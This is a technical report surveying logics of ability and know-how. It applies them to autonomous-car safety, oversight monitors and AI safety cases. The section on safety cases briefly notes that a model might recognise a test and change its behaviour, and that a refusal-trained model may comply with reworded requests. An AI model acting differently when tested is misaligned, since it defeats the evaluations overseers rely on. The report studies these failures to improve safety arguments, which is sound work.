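C can keep φ true for ever if φ is true now and C has an action after which, whatever the others do, C can still keep φ true. We can find the situations where this holds by starting with all those in which φ is true, removing any from which C has no action that is sure to stay inside the set, and repeating until no more can be removed. For "not at position 1" the set is {0, 2}, and neither position is removed, because robot 1 has a suitable action at each. For "at position 0" the set is {0}, and position 0 is removed at the first step because robot 1 has no such action there. The procedure also shows why a record without accidents is a poor guide to safety. A car that is going too fast to stop before a crowded crossing has not hit anyone yet, but it has already left the set of situations from which it can avoid doing so.

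Jamroga shows that for these formulas, agents do no better with strategies that use the whole history than with strategies that use only the current situation. Memory can matter when one strategy has to achieve several goals, as in ⟨robot⟩(◇clean ∧ ◇delivered), a formula of the larger logic ATL*. A robot without memory that returns to the same corridor after each task will choose the same task every time. These results assume that every agent can see the whole situation. If an agent cannot, its strategy has to be uniform, meaning it prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart.

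### Four meanings of "this system cannot cause harm"

Let *a* be the system and "others" be all other agents in the model. The claim that *a* cannot cause harm can mean any of the following, from strongest to weakest.

| Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm cannot happen at all | ⟨∅⟩¬harm | the road is empty |
| The others can prevent harm | ⟨others⟩¬harm | a pedestrian on the kerb can stay there |
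| The system cannot guarantee harm | ¬⟨a⟩harm | a car and a pedestrian choose sides at the same moment |
| The system does not know how to guarantee harm | ¬H_a harm | a far car detects a person but not their lane |

H_a φ stands for know-how, which requires a single action that guarantees φ in every situation a cannot distinguish from the actual one.

Each meaning implies the one below it. If no combination of actions leads to harm, then anything the others do prevents it. If the others have an action that prevents harm whatever the system does, then the system has no action that guarantees harm. Otherwise, both sides could take those actions, and harm would both happen and not happen. Finally, a system that cannot guarantee harm does not know how to guarantee it, because knowing how requires an action that guarantees harm in every situation the system cannot rule out, including the actual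 one.

None of these steps works in reverse. A pedestrian on the kerb can prevent a collision by staying there, but may step out instead. In the last row, the far car can guarantee a hit by keeping left, because the person is in the left lane. But it doesn't know how to guarantee one, because the person could also be in the right lane given the same reading, and no single action hits them in both cases.

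The difference between the second and third rows is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a car can no longer brake and must pass a pedestrian in the middle of the road on one side or the other. The pedestrian jumps to one side, and both choose their side at the same moment.

| | Pedestrian jumps left | Pedestrian jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes left | hit | no hit |
| Car goes right | no hit | hit |

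The car cannot guarantee a hit, because whichever side it takes, the pedestrian may jump to the other. The pedestrian cannot guarantee safety either, because the car may take whichever side they jump to. So ¬⟨car⟩hit is true and ⟨pedestrian⟩¬hit is false. Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, proves the same point with the game of matching pennies. If both choose at random, the car hits the pedestrian half the time, even though it is unable to ensure a hit.

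The result changes if the pedestrian can see which side the car takes and still has time to jump. They then need only a safe response to each of the car's actions, and they have one because the car cannot guarantee a hit. Engineers can use this when they design oversight. If a monitor sees each proposed action before it takes effect and has an effective response to each, it can prevent the harm. If it has to act at the same time as the system, having those responses may not be enough.

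Wang proposes ¬⟨a⟩harm, meaning that agent a cannot guarantee harm, as a direct way to state many AI safety requirements, but warns that it isn't a complete guarantee of safety because harm may still occur. Modellers often represent chance and the weather as one more agent, the environment. If a machine has a button that kills someone 99 times out of 100, the environment can still prevent the death, so the machine cannot guarantee it and therefore meets the requirement. The machine even meets the stronger requirement that the other agents can prevent harm, although the only one that can is the environment, which here represents chance. A requirement should name the agent who must be able to prevent the harm, as in ⟨operator⟩¬harm.

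### Combining agents can remove an inability

Wang gives the operator ¬⟨C⟩ its own symbol and works out which inferences it allows. Each of the following can be checked directly against the rule for ⟨C⟩.

| Premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A group cannot ensure φ | No part of the group can | yes |
| An agent cannot ensure φ | It cannot do so with help | no: one car cannot block a two-lane road, but two cars can |
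| An agent cannot ensure ψ, and φ entails ψ | It cannot ensure φ | yes |
| An agent cannot ensure φ ∧ ψ | It cannot ensure φ, or it cannot ensure ψ | no: a car can take either lane, but not both |
| An agent cannot ensure φ and cannot ensure ψ | It cannot ensure φ ∨ ψ | no: see below |
| An agent can ensure φ | The others cannot ensure φ | no: a driver and a pedestrian may each be able to prevent a collision |

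The failure for "or" is Kenny's card example again, and it can mislead anyone who checks hazards one at a time. Suppose a car is heading for Ann and Bob, and a bystander has time to pull only one of them away. The car cannot guarantee that it hits Ann, because the bystander may save her, and it cannot guarantee that it hits Bob for the same reason. But if it drives on, it will certainly hit at least one of them. An engineer who checked "cannot ensure that Ann is hit" and "cannot ensure that Bob is hit" would find both true and miss that the car can guarantee an injury.

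Help from other agents is the bigger problem in practice. A manufacturer may show that none of its cars can block an ambulance on a two-lane road alone, but two of them can by stopping side by side. Likewise, neither of Jamroga's robots can hold the carriage in place alone, but together they can. Inability therefore has to be checked for every group that might plausibly act together, including the system and its users. Checking the largest such group is enough, because if a group can't bring something about, no part of it can either. This check is conservative, because ⟨C⟩φ is true whenever the members of C have a joint action that brings about φ, even if they would never agree on it or find it.

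When the group includes every agent, this connects the weak meanings of "cannot" with the strongest. If all the agents together cannot ensure harm, then no combination of actions leads to harm, so it cannot happen. Thus ¬⟨N⟩harm is equivalent to ⟨∅⟩¬harm. To promise that a system cannot cause harm, whoever helps it, is therefore to promise that harm is impossible. This promise covers only the actions and agents in the model, and a new tool or a new kind of user can add to both.

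### What failed attempts show

Testers usually check whether a system can do something dangerous by trying to make it do so. The formula ¬⟨a⟩harm means that for every action the system could take, the others have some response that avoids harm. A failed attempt shows this for only one action, just as trying 1,000 of a safe's million combinations without success shows only that those 1,000 are wrong. If a method worked 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts would all fail with a probability of only about 5%, so after 300 failures the method's success rate is probably below 1%, but the success rate of untried methods is still unknown.

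One harmful run refutes the claim that harm cannot happen, but not the claim that the system cannot guarantee harm, because the run may have been a fluke, like a lucky bullseye.

An attempt can also fail because the subject didn't really try. A traditional definition of ability allows for this by saying that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. The philosopher Keith Lehrer objected with the case of someone who has a pathological aversion to red sweets. This person would take one if they chose to, but they can't make that choice, so in the ordinary sense they can't take one. The traditional definition may still be more useful for dangerous capabilities, because aversions can go away. For example, a language model trained to refuse a request may comply when a user words it differently.

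Some philosophers have adapted the traditional definition to language models. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the sampling method. A tester can check whether an output is directed at the task by varying the question. The output should change when the question changes in a way that matters for the task, and stay the same when only the phrasing changes. For example, a model told to answer 57 to everything gives the correct sum when asked for 23 + 34, but it would also answer 57 if asked for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

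The tester sets aside the outputs that fail this check before counting successes. Refusals and deliberately wrong answers are therefore not evidence that the model lacks the ability, and if a model refuses everything, the tester has no evidence either way. The definition also resembles the rule for ⟨C⟩, since it requires that *some* conditions work across the whole range of questions. To establish an inability, testers would have to show that no conditions work. Better prompts, such as those that get a model to reason step by step, have raised scores on many tasks without changing the model, so low scores with earlier prompts did not show that the model was unable to do those tasks. Since someone has to write the prompt, such tests measure the ability of a model and a person together.

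These difficulties affect safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aerospace, nuclear and automotive industries have long used them, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) describes how they have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers. One natural argument for a safety case is that the model is unable to do anything very bad.

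*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a template for claiming that a system is "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used". Covering every use adds every possible user to the coalition, and covering every modification adds actions that the original system may have lacked. The claim is therefore close to saying that the system can play no part in any serious harm. The template supports it with training that makes the model refuse disallowed instructions "across tested scenarios". Refusals are evidence of what the model does in those scenarios, but the claim is about what it could do in any scenario, after any modification. The paper also describes a control argument, in which the system is capable of serious harm but restrictions keep it from using that capability, provided that nobody removes them or steals the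 model's weights.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) reviews a safety case that originated at Google DeepMind, and favours arguing from control over arguing from inability. It lists the case's defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument, and several of them concern the inability branch. A model that recognises a test might adjust its behaviour, so failing the test would not show that it lacks the ability. Two of the claims rest on the same method of proxy evaluation, so they don't support each other independently. Tools, memory and accumulated context might also give the deployed model a capacity for stealth that the evaluated model did not have, which is another instance of the problem of combined agents. The review finds that many of the defeaters would be fatal to a case based on inability alone but are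 less serious for one that relies mainly on control, and that there are strong reasons to remove the inability branch.

A control argument claims that specific other agents can prevent harm, which is stronger than claiming that the system cannot guarantee it. The argument still needs evidence that those agents will act. For example, the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe could have braked, but she was looking at her phone.

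## Having a safe option and knowing which one it is

The operator in Tempe was able to brake, but she was looking at her phone and did not know that she had to. A car that is monitoring the road can also lack the information it needs to use an ability. Suppose the car in the crossing example is near the crossing in clear weather and its sensor reads "something ahead". If the person is in the left lane, the car can avoid them by keeping right, and if they are in the right lane, by keeping left. The car therefore knows that it has a safe option but not which one it is, because the reading is the same in both cases and no single action is safe in both.

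Two formulas express the difference:

- K⟨car⟩¬hit: in every situation the car cannot distinguish from the actual one, there is an action that avoids a hit.
- H ¬hit: there is an action that avoids a hit in every situation the car cannot distinguish from the actual one.

They differ only in the order of "every situation" and "there is an action". K⟨car⟩¬hit lets the action vary from one situation to another, while H ¬hit requires the same action in all of them. Philosophers call the weaker kind of knowledge *de dicto*, because the car knows that some action is safe, and the stronger kind *de re*, because it concerns a particular thing, here an action that the car knows to be safe. H ¬hit implies K⟨car⟩¬hit, since an action that works in all the situations works in each of them, but the near car shows that the converse fails.

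Putting K in front of ⟨a⟩ cannot express the *de re* claim, because the meaning of ⟨a⟩ already includes "there is an action". The survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) points out that K would have to go inside the operator, between "there is an action" and "that guarantees φ".

| Distance and reading | Possible roads | Safe actions | K⟨car⟩¬hit | H ¬hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far, any reading | depends on the reading | brake, whatever the road | true | true |
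| near, nothing ahead | E | all three | true | true |
| near, something ahead | L or R | right in L, left in R | true | false |
| near, unusable (fog) | E, L or R | all three in E, right in L, left in R | true | false |

In all twelve situations of the example, the car knows it has a safe option (K⟨car⟩¬hit is true), but in five of them there is no particular action it knows to be safe (H ¬hit is false). An engineer who required only the first property would pass this car, even though it cannot reliably avoid people once it is near them. One of the five situations is an empty road in fog, where every action is safe but the car does not know this of any particular action.

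Checking both formulas also shows what kind of repair could help. When K⟨car⟩¬hit is true and H ¬hit is false, a sensor that shows the person's lane is enough. If there is a person in each lane and the car is too close to brake, ⟨car⟩¬hit is false, and no sensor can help at that point.

### Strategies that nobody could follow

The first logic to combine knowledge with strategies did not distinguish having a safe option from knowing which one it is. In *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2002) added knowledge operators to ATL to create Alternating-time Temporal Epistemic Logic (ATEL). They wanted to plan for goals that concern knowledge, such as Alice's goal that Bob should know the combination of a safe. In ATEL, a strategy is any rule that assigns a choice to every history, even if it assigns different choices to situations the agent cannot tell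 apart. One of their formulas states that if Bob knows the combination, he is able to open the safe for as long as the combination stays the same. But in ATEL Bob is able to open the safe even if he doesn't know the combination, because "type whatever the combination is" counts as one of his strategies.

Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate the problem in *Constructive Knowledge* with a banker and a robber. The banker sets the code of a safe and leaves. If the robber types the right code, the safe opens, and if he types a wrong one, the vault door locks him in. According to ATEL, the robber can open the safe and even knows that he can.

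The usual repair is to allow only uniform strategies. A strategy σ is uniform if s ~ t implies σ(s) = σ(t). Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no uniform strategy that opens the safe. Once the banker sets it to 23087, "type 23087" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe. The robber has learned nothing, but as Jamroga and Ågotnes put it, he "magically" gets a strategy just by waiting a moment. He also knows that he has one, because for each possible code, some strategy opens the safe. Uniformity excludes strategies that nobody could follow, but it doesn't ensure that the agent knows which of the remaining strategies to follow.

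They distinguish four levels of ability. The examples here are about a car that is too close to brake:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent knows which uniform strategy works | A sensor shows that the person is in the left lane |
| The agent knows only that some uniform strategy works | The sensor reads "something ahead", and only one lane can be occupied |
| A uniform strategy works, but the agent may not know this | Only the left lane is occupied, but the reading could also mean that both are |
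| The agent could happen to do the right thing, but no uniform strategy guarantees it | The person has yet to step into one of the lanes, and the sensor will not show which |

Each level implies the ones below it. ATEL can express only the lowest.

To express the highest level, Jamroga and Ågotnes introduce an operator for constructive knowledge, written 𝕂 here. The ordinary formula K_a⟨a⟩φ requires a strategy that guarantees φ in each indistinguishable situation, but the strategy may differ between situations. The formula 𝕂_a⟨a⟩φ is true only if one uniform strategy guarantees φ from all of them, so it has the same meaning as H_a φ. This notation also lets one agent know the strategy and another carry it out, as when a company hires consultants to work out a plan that its employees then follow. Similarly, 𝕂_camera⟨car⟩¬hit can be true of a roadside camera that sees both lanes, even though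 the car itself does not know which way to steer.

The drawback of Jamroga and Ågotnes's logic is that it is unusual. They evaluate formulas in sets of situations, and a formula can be true in each member of a set but false in the set as a whole. Constructive knowledge satisfies the laws of belief, but the law that whatever an agent knows is true holds only for a restricted class of formulas.

Herzig and Troquard (2006), in *Knowing How to Play*, get the right order of quantifiers without this step. They use a logic of agency from philosophy that has an operator for what an agent ensures by its current choice, and they add Kstit_a φ, which means that a knows its current choice ensures φ. An agent knows how to achieve φ if it could make a choice for which Kstit_a(φ at the next moment) would be true. This puts "there is a choice" outside the knowledge operator and "ensures" inside it.

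Herzig and Troquard give the example of a blind agent in a room with a lamp and a switch. The agent can flick the switch or do nothing, and one of these will leave the lamp on, but the agent cannot tell which. To model this, they treat choices in different situations as the same if the bodily movement is the same, so turning the lamp on and turning it off both count as flicking the switch. They also assume that agents always know which choices are open to them. A modeller who follows them should therefore give a car the action "apply the brakes" rather than "slow down". The car always knows that it can apply the brakes, but if they can fail silently, it doesn't know that this will slow it down.

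### Know-how as a basic notion

Other logicians give know-how its own operator instead of building it out of knowledge and ability. In *A Logic of Knowing How*, Wang (2015) writes Kh(ψ, φ) for "the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ". The formula is true if one sequence of actions can always be completed from every situation where ψ is true, and always ends with φ true. For example, someone may be lost on a floor of a building and know only that they are at one of several marked places. If going right and then up leads to safety from all of those places, they know how to reach safety without knowing where they are. Someone who happens to buy a winning lottery ticket did not know how to win, because buying that ticket did not guarantee a win.

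The condition ψ allows an agent to have know-how that it cannot use at the moment. A cook who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake, given the ingredients. In the crossing example, Kh(far, ¬hit) is true because the car can brake. It remains true when the car is near and cannot use this know-how, which resembles the general ability of a tennis player who has no racquet. Wang suggests requiring both Kh(ψ, φ) and K ψ for know-how that an agent can use now. When the car is near, neither "far" nor "near" meets both requirements as ψ, because K far is false (the car knows that it is near) and Kh(near, ¬hit) is false.

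Wang's operator concerns only where a plan ends. A car could hit someone on the way to its destination, and its plan would still make Kh(home, destination) true. *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (Areces, Fervari and colleagues, 2023) reviews several extensions, including one with a third condition that must be true at the intermediate steps. A safety engineer needs that version, with "nobody hit" as the third condition.

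An agent following a fixed sequence of actions also can't adjust to what has happened so far. *Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) therefore allows branching strategies and uses a know-how operator alongside K. In its example, a doctor has to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. Without the allergy, pills will cure the pain and surgery is not an option. With the allergy, surgery will certainly work, but pills may not. If the doctor can test for the allergy, she knows how to cure the pain, because she can operate if the test is positive and prescribe pills if it is negative. If no test is available, she knows that there is a cure but not which one it is. A near car would be like the doctor with the test if it could measure the person's lane and still have time to steer.

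Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, give separate operators to knowledge, ability and know-how. Their know-how operator looks only one step ahead, whereas the strategies of Fervari and colleagues may take any finite number of steps. Both definitions fit the meaning of H, but some of the laws differ:

| Law | In words | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| H φ → K H φ | An agent with know-how knows that it has it | yes | yes |
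| ¬H φ → K ¬H φ | An agent without it knows that it lacks it | yes | yes |
| H φ ∧ H ψ → H(φ ∧ ψ) | Know-how for two separate goals is know-how for both at once | no | no |
| K φ → H φ | An agent knows how to achieve what it knows is already true | no: φ may stop being true | yes, by doing nothing |
| H H φ → H φ | An agent that knows how to reach a position where it has know-how already has it | no: this may take two steps | yes |

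The two laws at the top hold for the same reason as the introspection laws for K. Whether one action works throughout a group of indistinguishable situations does not depend on which of them is the actual one. A car's local state therefore determines whether the car knows how to avoid a hit, and a program can use this to decide when to call for help or slow down. The third law fails. In an example from Fervari and colleagues, someone may know how to get drunk and know how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk.

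The principle H φ → K H φ looks less plausible for an agent that has to search for its plan. Wang notes that the definition may introduce a new kind of logical omniscience, in which an agent knows how to do everything for which it has a good plan. Areces and colleagues respond that an agent can fail to use a good plan because it is unaware of the plan or cannot tell it apart from a bad one. In their logic, an agent knows how to do something only if every plan it cannot distinguish from the good one also works. For a car, H ¬hit means only that the local state is enough to identify a safe action, not that the planner will find it in time.

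### What the agent remembers

An agent can lose know-how by forgetting. Suppose the person stands still, and a camera shows which lane they are in while the car is far away, but glare then reduces the reading to "something ahead". If the software keeps the earlier result, the car still knows which lane is free when it gets near. If the software discards that result, the car's local state when near is the same whether the person is on the left or the right, so H ¬hit is false. Uber's software lost information in a similar way when it dropped an object's earlier positions.

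Remembering one's own actions can also be enough to know which option is safe. In Naumov and Tao's main example, a traveller comes to a fork with a sign stating that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She has a way to reach prosperity and knows that she has one, but she doesn't know which road it is. Naumov and Tao then add an earlier junction. If she goes left there, she comes to a fork where the left road is the good one, and if she goes right, she comes to an identical-looking fork where the right road is the good one. A traveller who remembers her last turn knows which fork she is at and therefore which road to take, but one who has forgotten it doesn't, even though she recognised the place where she started.

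Naumov and Tao assume in this paper that agents have no memory beyond what the current situation records. In *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (2017), they assume instead that agents remember everything they have observed and done, and find that adding one law accounts for the difference. For a single agent, the law is H φ → H K φ, meaning that if the agent knows how to achieve φ, it knows how to reach a state where it knows φ is true. The law holds because the agent remembers what it did and can work out the result. Fervari and colleagues build the same law into their definition but admit that it does not suit forgetful agents. For example, a sober person may know how to get drunk without knowing how to reach a state in which they know they are drunk.

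Engineers should therefore be careful about assuming perfect recall when they check for know-how. If they assume it, they may conclude that a car has a safe plan when its program has already deleted the data the plan depends on.

### Know-how in a group

Cars that share sensor data can together have know-how that none of them has alone. Suppose a road has three lanes, exactly one of which is free, and a car is approaching too fast to stop. It can see only that the left lane is occupied, so it can't tell whether the middle or the right lane is free. An oncoming car can see only that the right lane is occupied, so it can't tell whether the left or the middle lane is free. Neither car knows where the first car should go, but their combined observations show that the middle lane is free.

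Logicians call this kind of knowledge distributed knowledge. A group C has distributed knowledge of φ, written K_C φ, if φ is true in every situation that no member of C can distinguish from the actual one. Group know-how, written H_C φ, requires a joint action that guarantees φ in all of those situations. The three-lane example has the same structure as one used by Naumov and Tao, who mention communication between self-driving cars as a reason to study such groups.

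Sometimes one agent in a group has the information and another has the control. Herzig and Troquard add a lame agent to the room with the blind one, who can't see the lamp. The lame agent can see whether the lamp is on but cannot reach the switch. Neither agent alone knows how to make sure the lamp is on, but together they do.

H_C φ can be true even if the members have told each other nothing. If the oncoming car's message is lost, the group's know-how is unchanged, but the approaching car still has to guess. So a safety requirement should state that the car that steers has the know-how itself at the moment when it has to choose. The group formula is useful earlier, when engineers decide whether to install a data link. If the formula is false, no exchange of the available data would be enough, and even if it is true, they still have to show that the data will arrive in time.

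Even complete information may not be enough for agents that have to act together. Suppose two cars meet head-on and will miss each other if both swerve to their own left or both to their own right. Both cars know that either plan works, but if each chooses separately, one may swerve left and the other right, and they will collide. Jamroga and Ågotnes make a similar point about a gang of robbers. If the robbers can talk beforehand, they can pool what they know and agree on a plan. If they can't, each must find the same plan and know that the others have found it too. A "boss" could choose for everyone, or, in the case of the cars, both could follow a fixed rule such as always swerving right.

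Verifying each vehicle separately and combining the results is also risky. In Naumov and Tao's one-step logic, if one group knows how to achieve φ and another group with no members in common knows how to achieve ψ, then together they know how to achieve φ ∧ ψ. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, study groups whose plans can take several steps, as when one mathematician knows how to prove a lemma and another knows how to derive a theorem from it. They show that the law fails for such groups. The two plans may reach their goals after different numbers of steps, so φ may no longer be true by the time ψ is. The actions may also be incompatible, like opening and closing the same door. One-step logics like Naumov and Tao's rule out such conflicts because know-how must guarantee the result whatever the other agents do. In Liu and Wang's logic, agents outside the group do not affect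 the result of its actions. A test showing that each of two cars knows how to cross a junction while the other is parked is closer to their notion, and it doesn't show that both cars can cross at once.

### Should a safety requirement always demand know-how?

There is a good case for requiring a machine to know how to do whatever it must be able to do. The book chapter *Know-How* considers a robot that helps a disabled person and should know how to climb the stairs when called. For a given design, this requirement might reduce to having charged batteries, a light load and legs that extend far enough. The chapter contrasts know-how with raw ability, which an agent has as long as the right actions are available to it, even if it could not choose them correctly, so a requirement of raw ability would accept the near car.

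Requiring that a system not know how to cause harm can be too weak, because the requirement may hold only until the system gets more information. For example, a distant car that detects a person but not their lane does not know how to hit them, but it would know how as soon as it learned the lane.

In an emergency, a rule that allows only actions known to be safe can forbid every option. When the car is near and the sensor reads "something ahead", H ¬hit is false, so the rule forbids braking, keeping left and keeping right, even though the car has to do one of them. Uber's test car had a rule of this kind, which kept it from braking hard in Tempe when braking could only have softened the impact.

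A weaker standard comes from a logic by van Otterloo and Jonker, which Jamroga and Ågotnes describe. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds in every indistinguishable situation where the other succeeds, and in at least one more. The standard is never to use a dominated strategy. For the near car with the goal of not hitting anyone, the actions succeed on these roads:

| Reading | Brake | Keep left | Keep right |
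|---|---|---|---|
| something ahead (L or R) | neither | R | L |
| unusable (E, L or R) | E | E and R | E and L |

Keeping left and keeping right both dominate braking, and neither dominates the other. The car should therefore steer, although it may still hit the person. When the agent knows how to stay safe, this standard agrees with the know-how requirement. An action that succeeds in every situation the agent cannot rule out dominates every action that fails in at least one of them, so only guaranteed actions remain. An engineer can use the same rule for ordinary driving and for emergencies.

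The rule does not choose between left and right. If people stand in the left lane nine times out of ten, the car should keep right, but justifying that choice requires probabilities. The rule also treats every collision as equally bad. The crossing example considers only whether the car hits someone, but real brakes reduce the impact speed even when applied too late to prevent a collision. If the goal were "no hit above 10 mph", braking might succeed in both L and R, and the car would then know how to achieve it. Before dropping the know-how requirement in an emergency, engineers should check whether the car can guarantee a more modest result.

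They can also require know-how earlier. At the crossing, a car that is still far away always knows how to avoid a hit, because it can brake. It loses this know-how only if it drives on while the reading is "something ahead" or unusable. They could therefore require a car that knows how to avoid a hit to choose an action after which it will still know how. Taken literally, this would make a car crawl past every parked van, since somebody might step out from behind it. Designers have to limit what the car must allow for, as UN Regulation No. 157 does when it assumes a maximum speed for approaching vehicles. Somebody will eventually violate the designers' assumptions, and the car will then need a rule for choosing among actions when none is guaranteed to avoid a hit.

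## Predicting an outcome and warning in time

When none of a car's actions is sure to avoid a collision, the driver may still be able to help, because they can see things the sensors miss. The driver needs a warning early enough to react, so the car has to predict where its current action will lead. Tao and Zhang (2025) propose a logic for such predictions in *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*. Their motivating examples include the Tempe crash and a 2023 crash in which a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, did not slow down for a school bus showing its stop sign and struck a teenager. They argue that a reliable car should warn its driver when it predicts a possible bad outcome, even if it cannot classify what it has detected.

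### What an agent's cognition allows

Tao and Zhang's models are games with a single round. A play consists of a starting situation, the action each agent takes in it, and the outcome that follows. The modeller lists which plays can occur, and may list several that differ only in their outcome. Formulas describe whole plays, so they can be about the road, what the car does, or whether it hits anyone.

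K φ is true if φ is true in every play that starts in a situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. These plays include all the actions the agent might take, so K expresses what the agent knows before it acts.

Each agent also has a cognition relation, which represents how it interprets its information. Within each group of indistinguishable situations, the agent's cognition allows some and rules out the others, possibly including the actual one. Cognition therefore works much like belief, except that it may allow no situations at all. Tao and Zhang permit this because sensors can fail, citing a doorbell camera that does not recognise delivery people below −4°F.

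The new operator is A. The formula A φ is true if and only if the agent has an action d such that φ is true in every play that starts in a situation compatible with the agent's cognition and in which the agent takes d.

Suppose a car in the crossing example is far away and its sensor reads "something ahead". Its cognition allows both L and R, and braking avoids a hit in both, so A(no hit) is true. When cognition allows every indistinguishable situation, as it does here, A φ means the same as the know-how formula H φ. Now suppose the sensor wrongly reads "nothing ahead" and the car's cognition allows only the empty road. A(no hit) is still true, but the car may now rely on keeping left, which hits a person in the left lane. Tao and Zhang interpret the school-bus crash as a case like this, in which the car's system wrongly considered it safe to drive on.

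Their system has six axioms. Three of them are the laws of truth, closure and negative introspection for K. The other three concern A, with ⊥ standing for a sentence that is always false:

- K(φ → ψ) → (A φ → A ψ). If a car knows that it will hit a pedestrian if it keeps driving, then A(keeps driving) implies A(hit).
- A φ → K A φ. Tao and Zhang apply this to hitting an obstacle. Once the car has concluded A(hit), it knows A(hit), and it should alert the driver.
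- ¬A ⊥. This excludes agents that have lost their cognition altogether, for example because the system has shut down.

They leave out A(φ → ψ) → (A φ → A ψ) because the two premises may depend on different actions, which is also why ability lacks this law. They also use A φ to mean that the agent can explain φ, which is separate from whether it can foresee φ.

### Strategies that depend on trusted data

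A cognition relation shows which situations the agent rules out but not why. *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies* (Jiang and Naumov, 2023), where "doxastic" means "concerning belief", derives a similar restriction from the data an agent trusts. Its example is a Patriot missile battery that tried to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in Saudi Arabia in February 1991. The radar measured the Scud's position and speed correctly, but the Patriot calculated the time by multiplying a count of tenths of a second by a slightly inaccurate value of 0.1. After more than 100 hours of operation, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel over 500 metres. The Patriot aimed in the wrong direction, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers.

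Jiang and Naumov write [C]ₓᵀ φ for "data X give group C a strategy for φ, assuming that data T are trustworthy". The formula is true if C has a joint action that leads to φ from every situation that agrees with the actual one on X and in which T is trustworthy. For the Patriot, X and T both consist of position, speed and time. The definition has the same form as the one for A, with trust in place of cognition. If T is empty, the strategy doesn't depend on trusting any data, so having it means knowing how to achieve φ.

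This notation is useful to an engineer because T names the data that have to be right. A designer who has to list "time" among the trusted data has a reason to check the clock. Jiang and Naumov also distinguish data that must be trustworthy before the action from data that must be trustworthy after it. In their example, 25 people vote on a regulation, and a newspaper reports that ten of them plan to vote yes. Three undecided members can get the regulation passed by voting yes, provided that the newspaper's report before the vote and the teller's count after it are both correct. Similarly, a car that hands over control relies on its road sensors beforehand and, afterwards, on the sensor that detects whether the driver is holding the wheel.

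### Two repairs to the axioms

Tao and Zhang try to prove that their axioms are true in every game and that every formula true in all games follows from the axioms, but both proofs have a gap. The two checks below and the repairs are original to this report.

The axiom ¬A ⊥ is false in some games. Suppose a modeller adds "reverse" to the car's actions at the crossing but lists no plays in which the car reverses. A ⊥ means that the car has an action such that ⊥ is true in every allowed play in which it takes that action. "Reverse" qualifies, because there are no such plays. So A ⊥ is true, as is A φ for every other φ, which means the car counts as able to avoid a hit in any circumstances. The same thing happens if the car's cognition allows no situations.

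The axiom needs a condition that excludes both cases. Whenever a play starts in some situation, each of the agent's actions must be taken in some play that starts in a situation the agent's cognition allows. Naumov and Yuan (2019), in *Intelligence in Strategic Games*, suggest that a modeller using a related logic can similarly exclude games without an outcome and add the matching axiom. However, this condition prevents cognition from being empty where a play starts, so the logic can no longer describe the doorbell in cold weather.

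The other gap is that the axioms do not imply A ⊤, where ⊤ is a sentence that is always true. A ⊤ is true in every game, since ⊤ holds whatever the agent does. We can show that it does not follow from the axioms by taking any model of knowledge and counting every formula that begins with A as false. The axioms for K are unaffected. K(φ → ψ) → (A φ → A ψ) and A φ → K A φ are true because A φ is false, and ¬A ⊥ is true because A ⊥ is false. The rules of inference preserve truth throughout the model, so everything that follows from the axioms is true under this interpretation, but A ⊤ is false.

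Adding A ⊤ as a seventh axiom fixes this. We can then derive K φ → A φ, which means that an agent can ensure whatever it knows will be true in any case. Tao and Zhang's completeness proof lacks this step. The corresponding law fails for one-step know-how, but it holds here because φ describes the whole play. Naumov and Yuan include a rule that yields the counterpart of A ⊤, and in Jiang and Naumov's system the counterpart follows from the axioms.

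With both repairs the proof works, but it also implies that K and A alone cannot express that a car has misread the road. In the game the proof constructs, an agent's cognition allows every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. So any set of formulas true of a car with mistaken cognition is also true of some car whose cognition does not rule out any situation it should consider.

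### Being able to cause a hit and foreseeing one

Tao and Zhang want A(hit) to mean that the car can foresee that its current action leads to a hit, and they want the car to warn its driver when this is true. Suppose the car at the crossing has a better sensor, which shows the person's lane. The car is far away and the person is in the left lane. Keeping left would certainly hit them, so A(hit) is true. Braking would certainly avoid them, so A(no hit) is also true. Both formulas are true whether the car brakes, keeps left or keeps right. An alarm tied to A(hit) would therefore sound whenever the far car detected a person, even while it was braking for them.

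With the original sensor, the far car does not know how to hit the person, so A(hit) is false and the alarm never sounds at this distance, even if the car keeps left and hits them. With the better sensor, the alarm would sound for every pedestrian.

The problem is that A φ requires only that *some* action leads to φ, not that the agent is taking it. A(hit) is a reasonable formula for a dangerous capability, since it means that the car could hit someone on purpose if its view of the road is right. A warning needs an operator for the action the car is actually taking. Let F φ be true in a play if φ is true in every play that

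- starts in a situation the agent's cognition allows, and
- has the agent taking the same action as it does in the actual play.

F stands for foresight. In the example with the better sensor, F(hit) is true if the car keeps left, and F(no hit) is true if it brakes or keeps right. F φ implies A φ, because the current action is one of those available, but A φ does not imply F φ.

Since F concerns a single action, it satisfies the law that A violates: if F(φ → ψ) and F φ, then F ψ. But F φ → K F φ fails, because K describes what the car knows before acting, when it may not yet have chosen an action. Once it has chosen a command, that command and its local state determine whether F φ is true. A program can therefore check F φ between choosing a command and carrying it out, which is a good time to decide whether to warn someone.

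### Knowledge before, during and after acting

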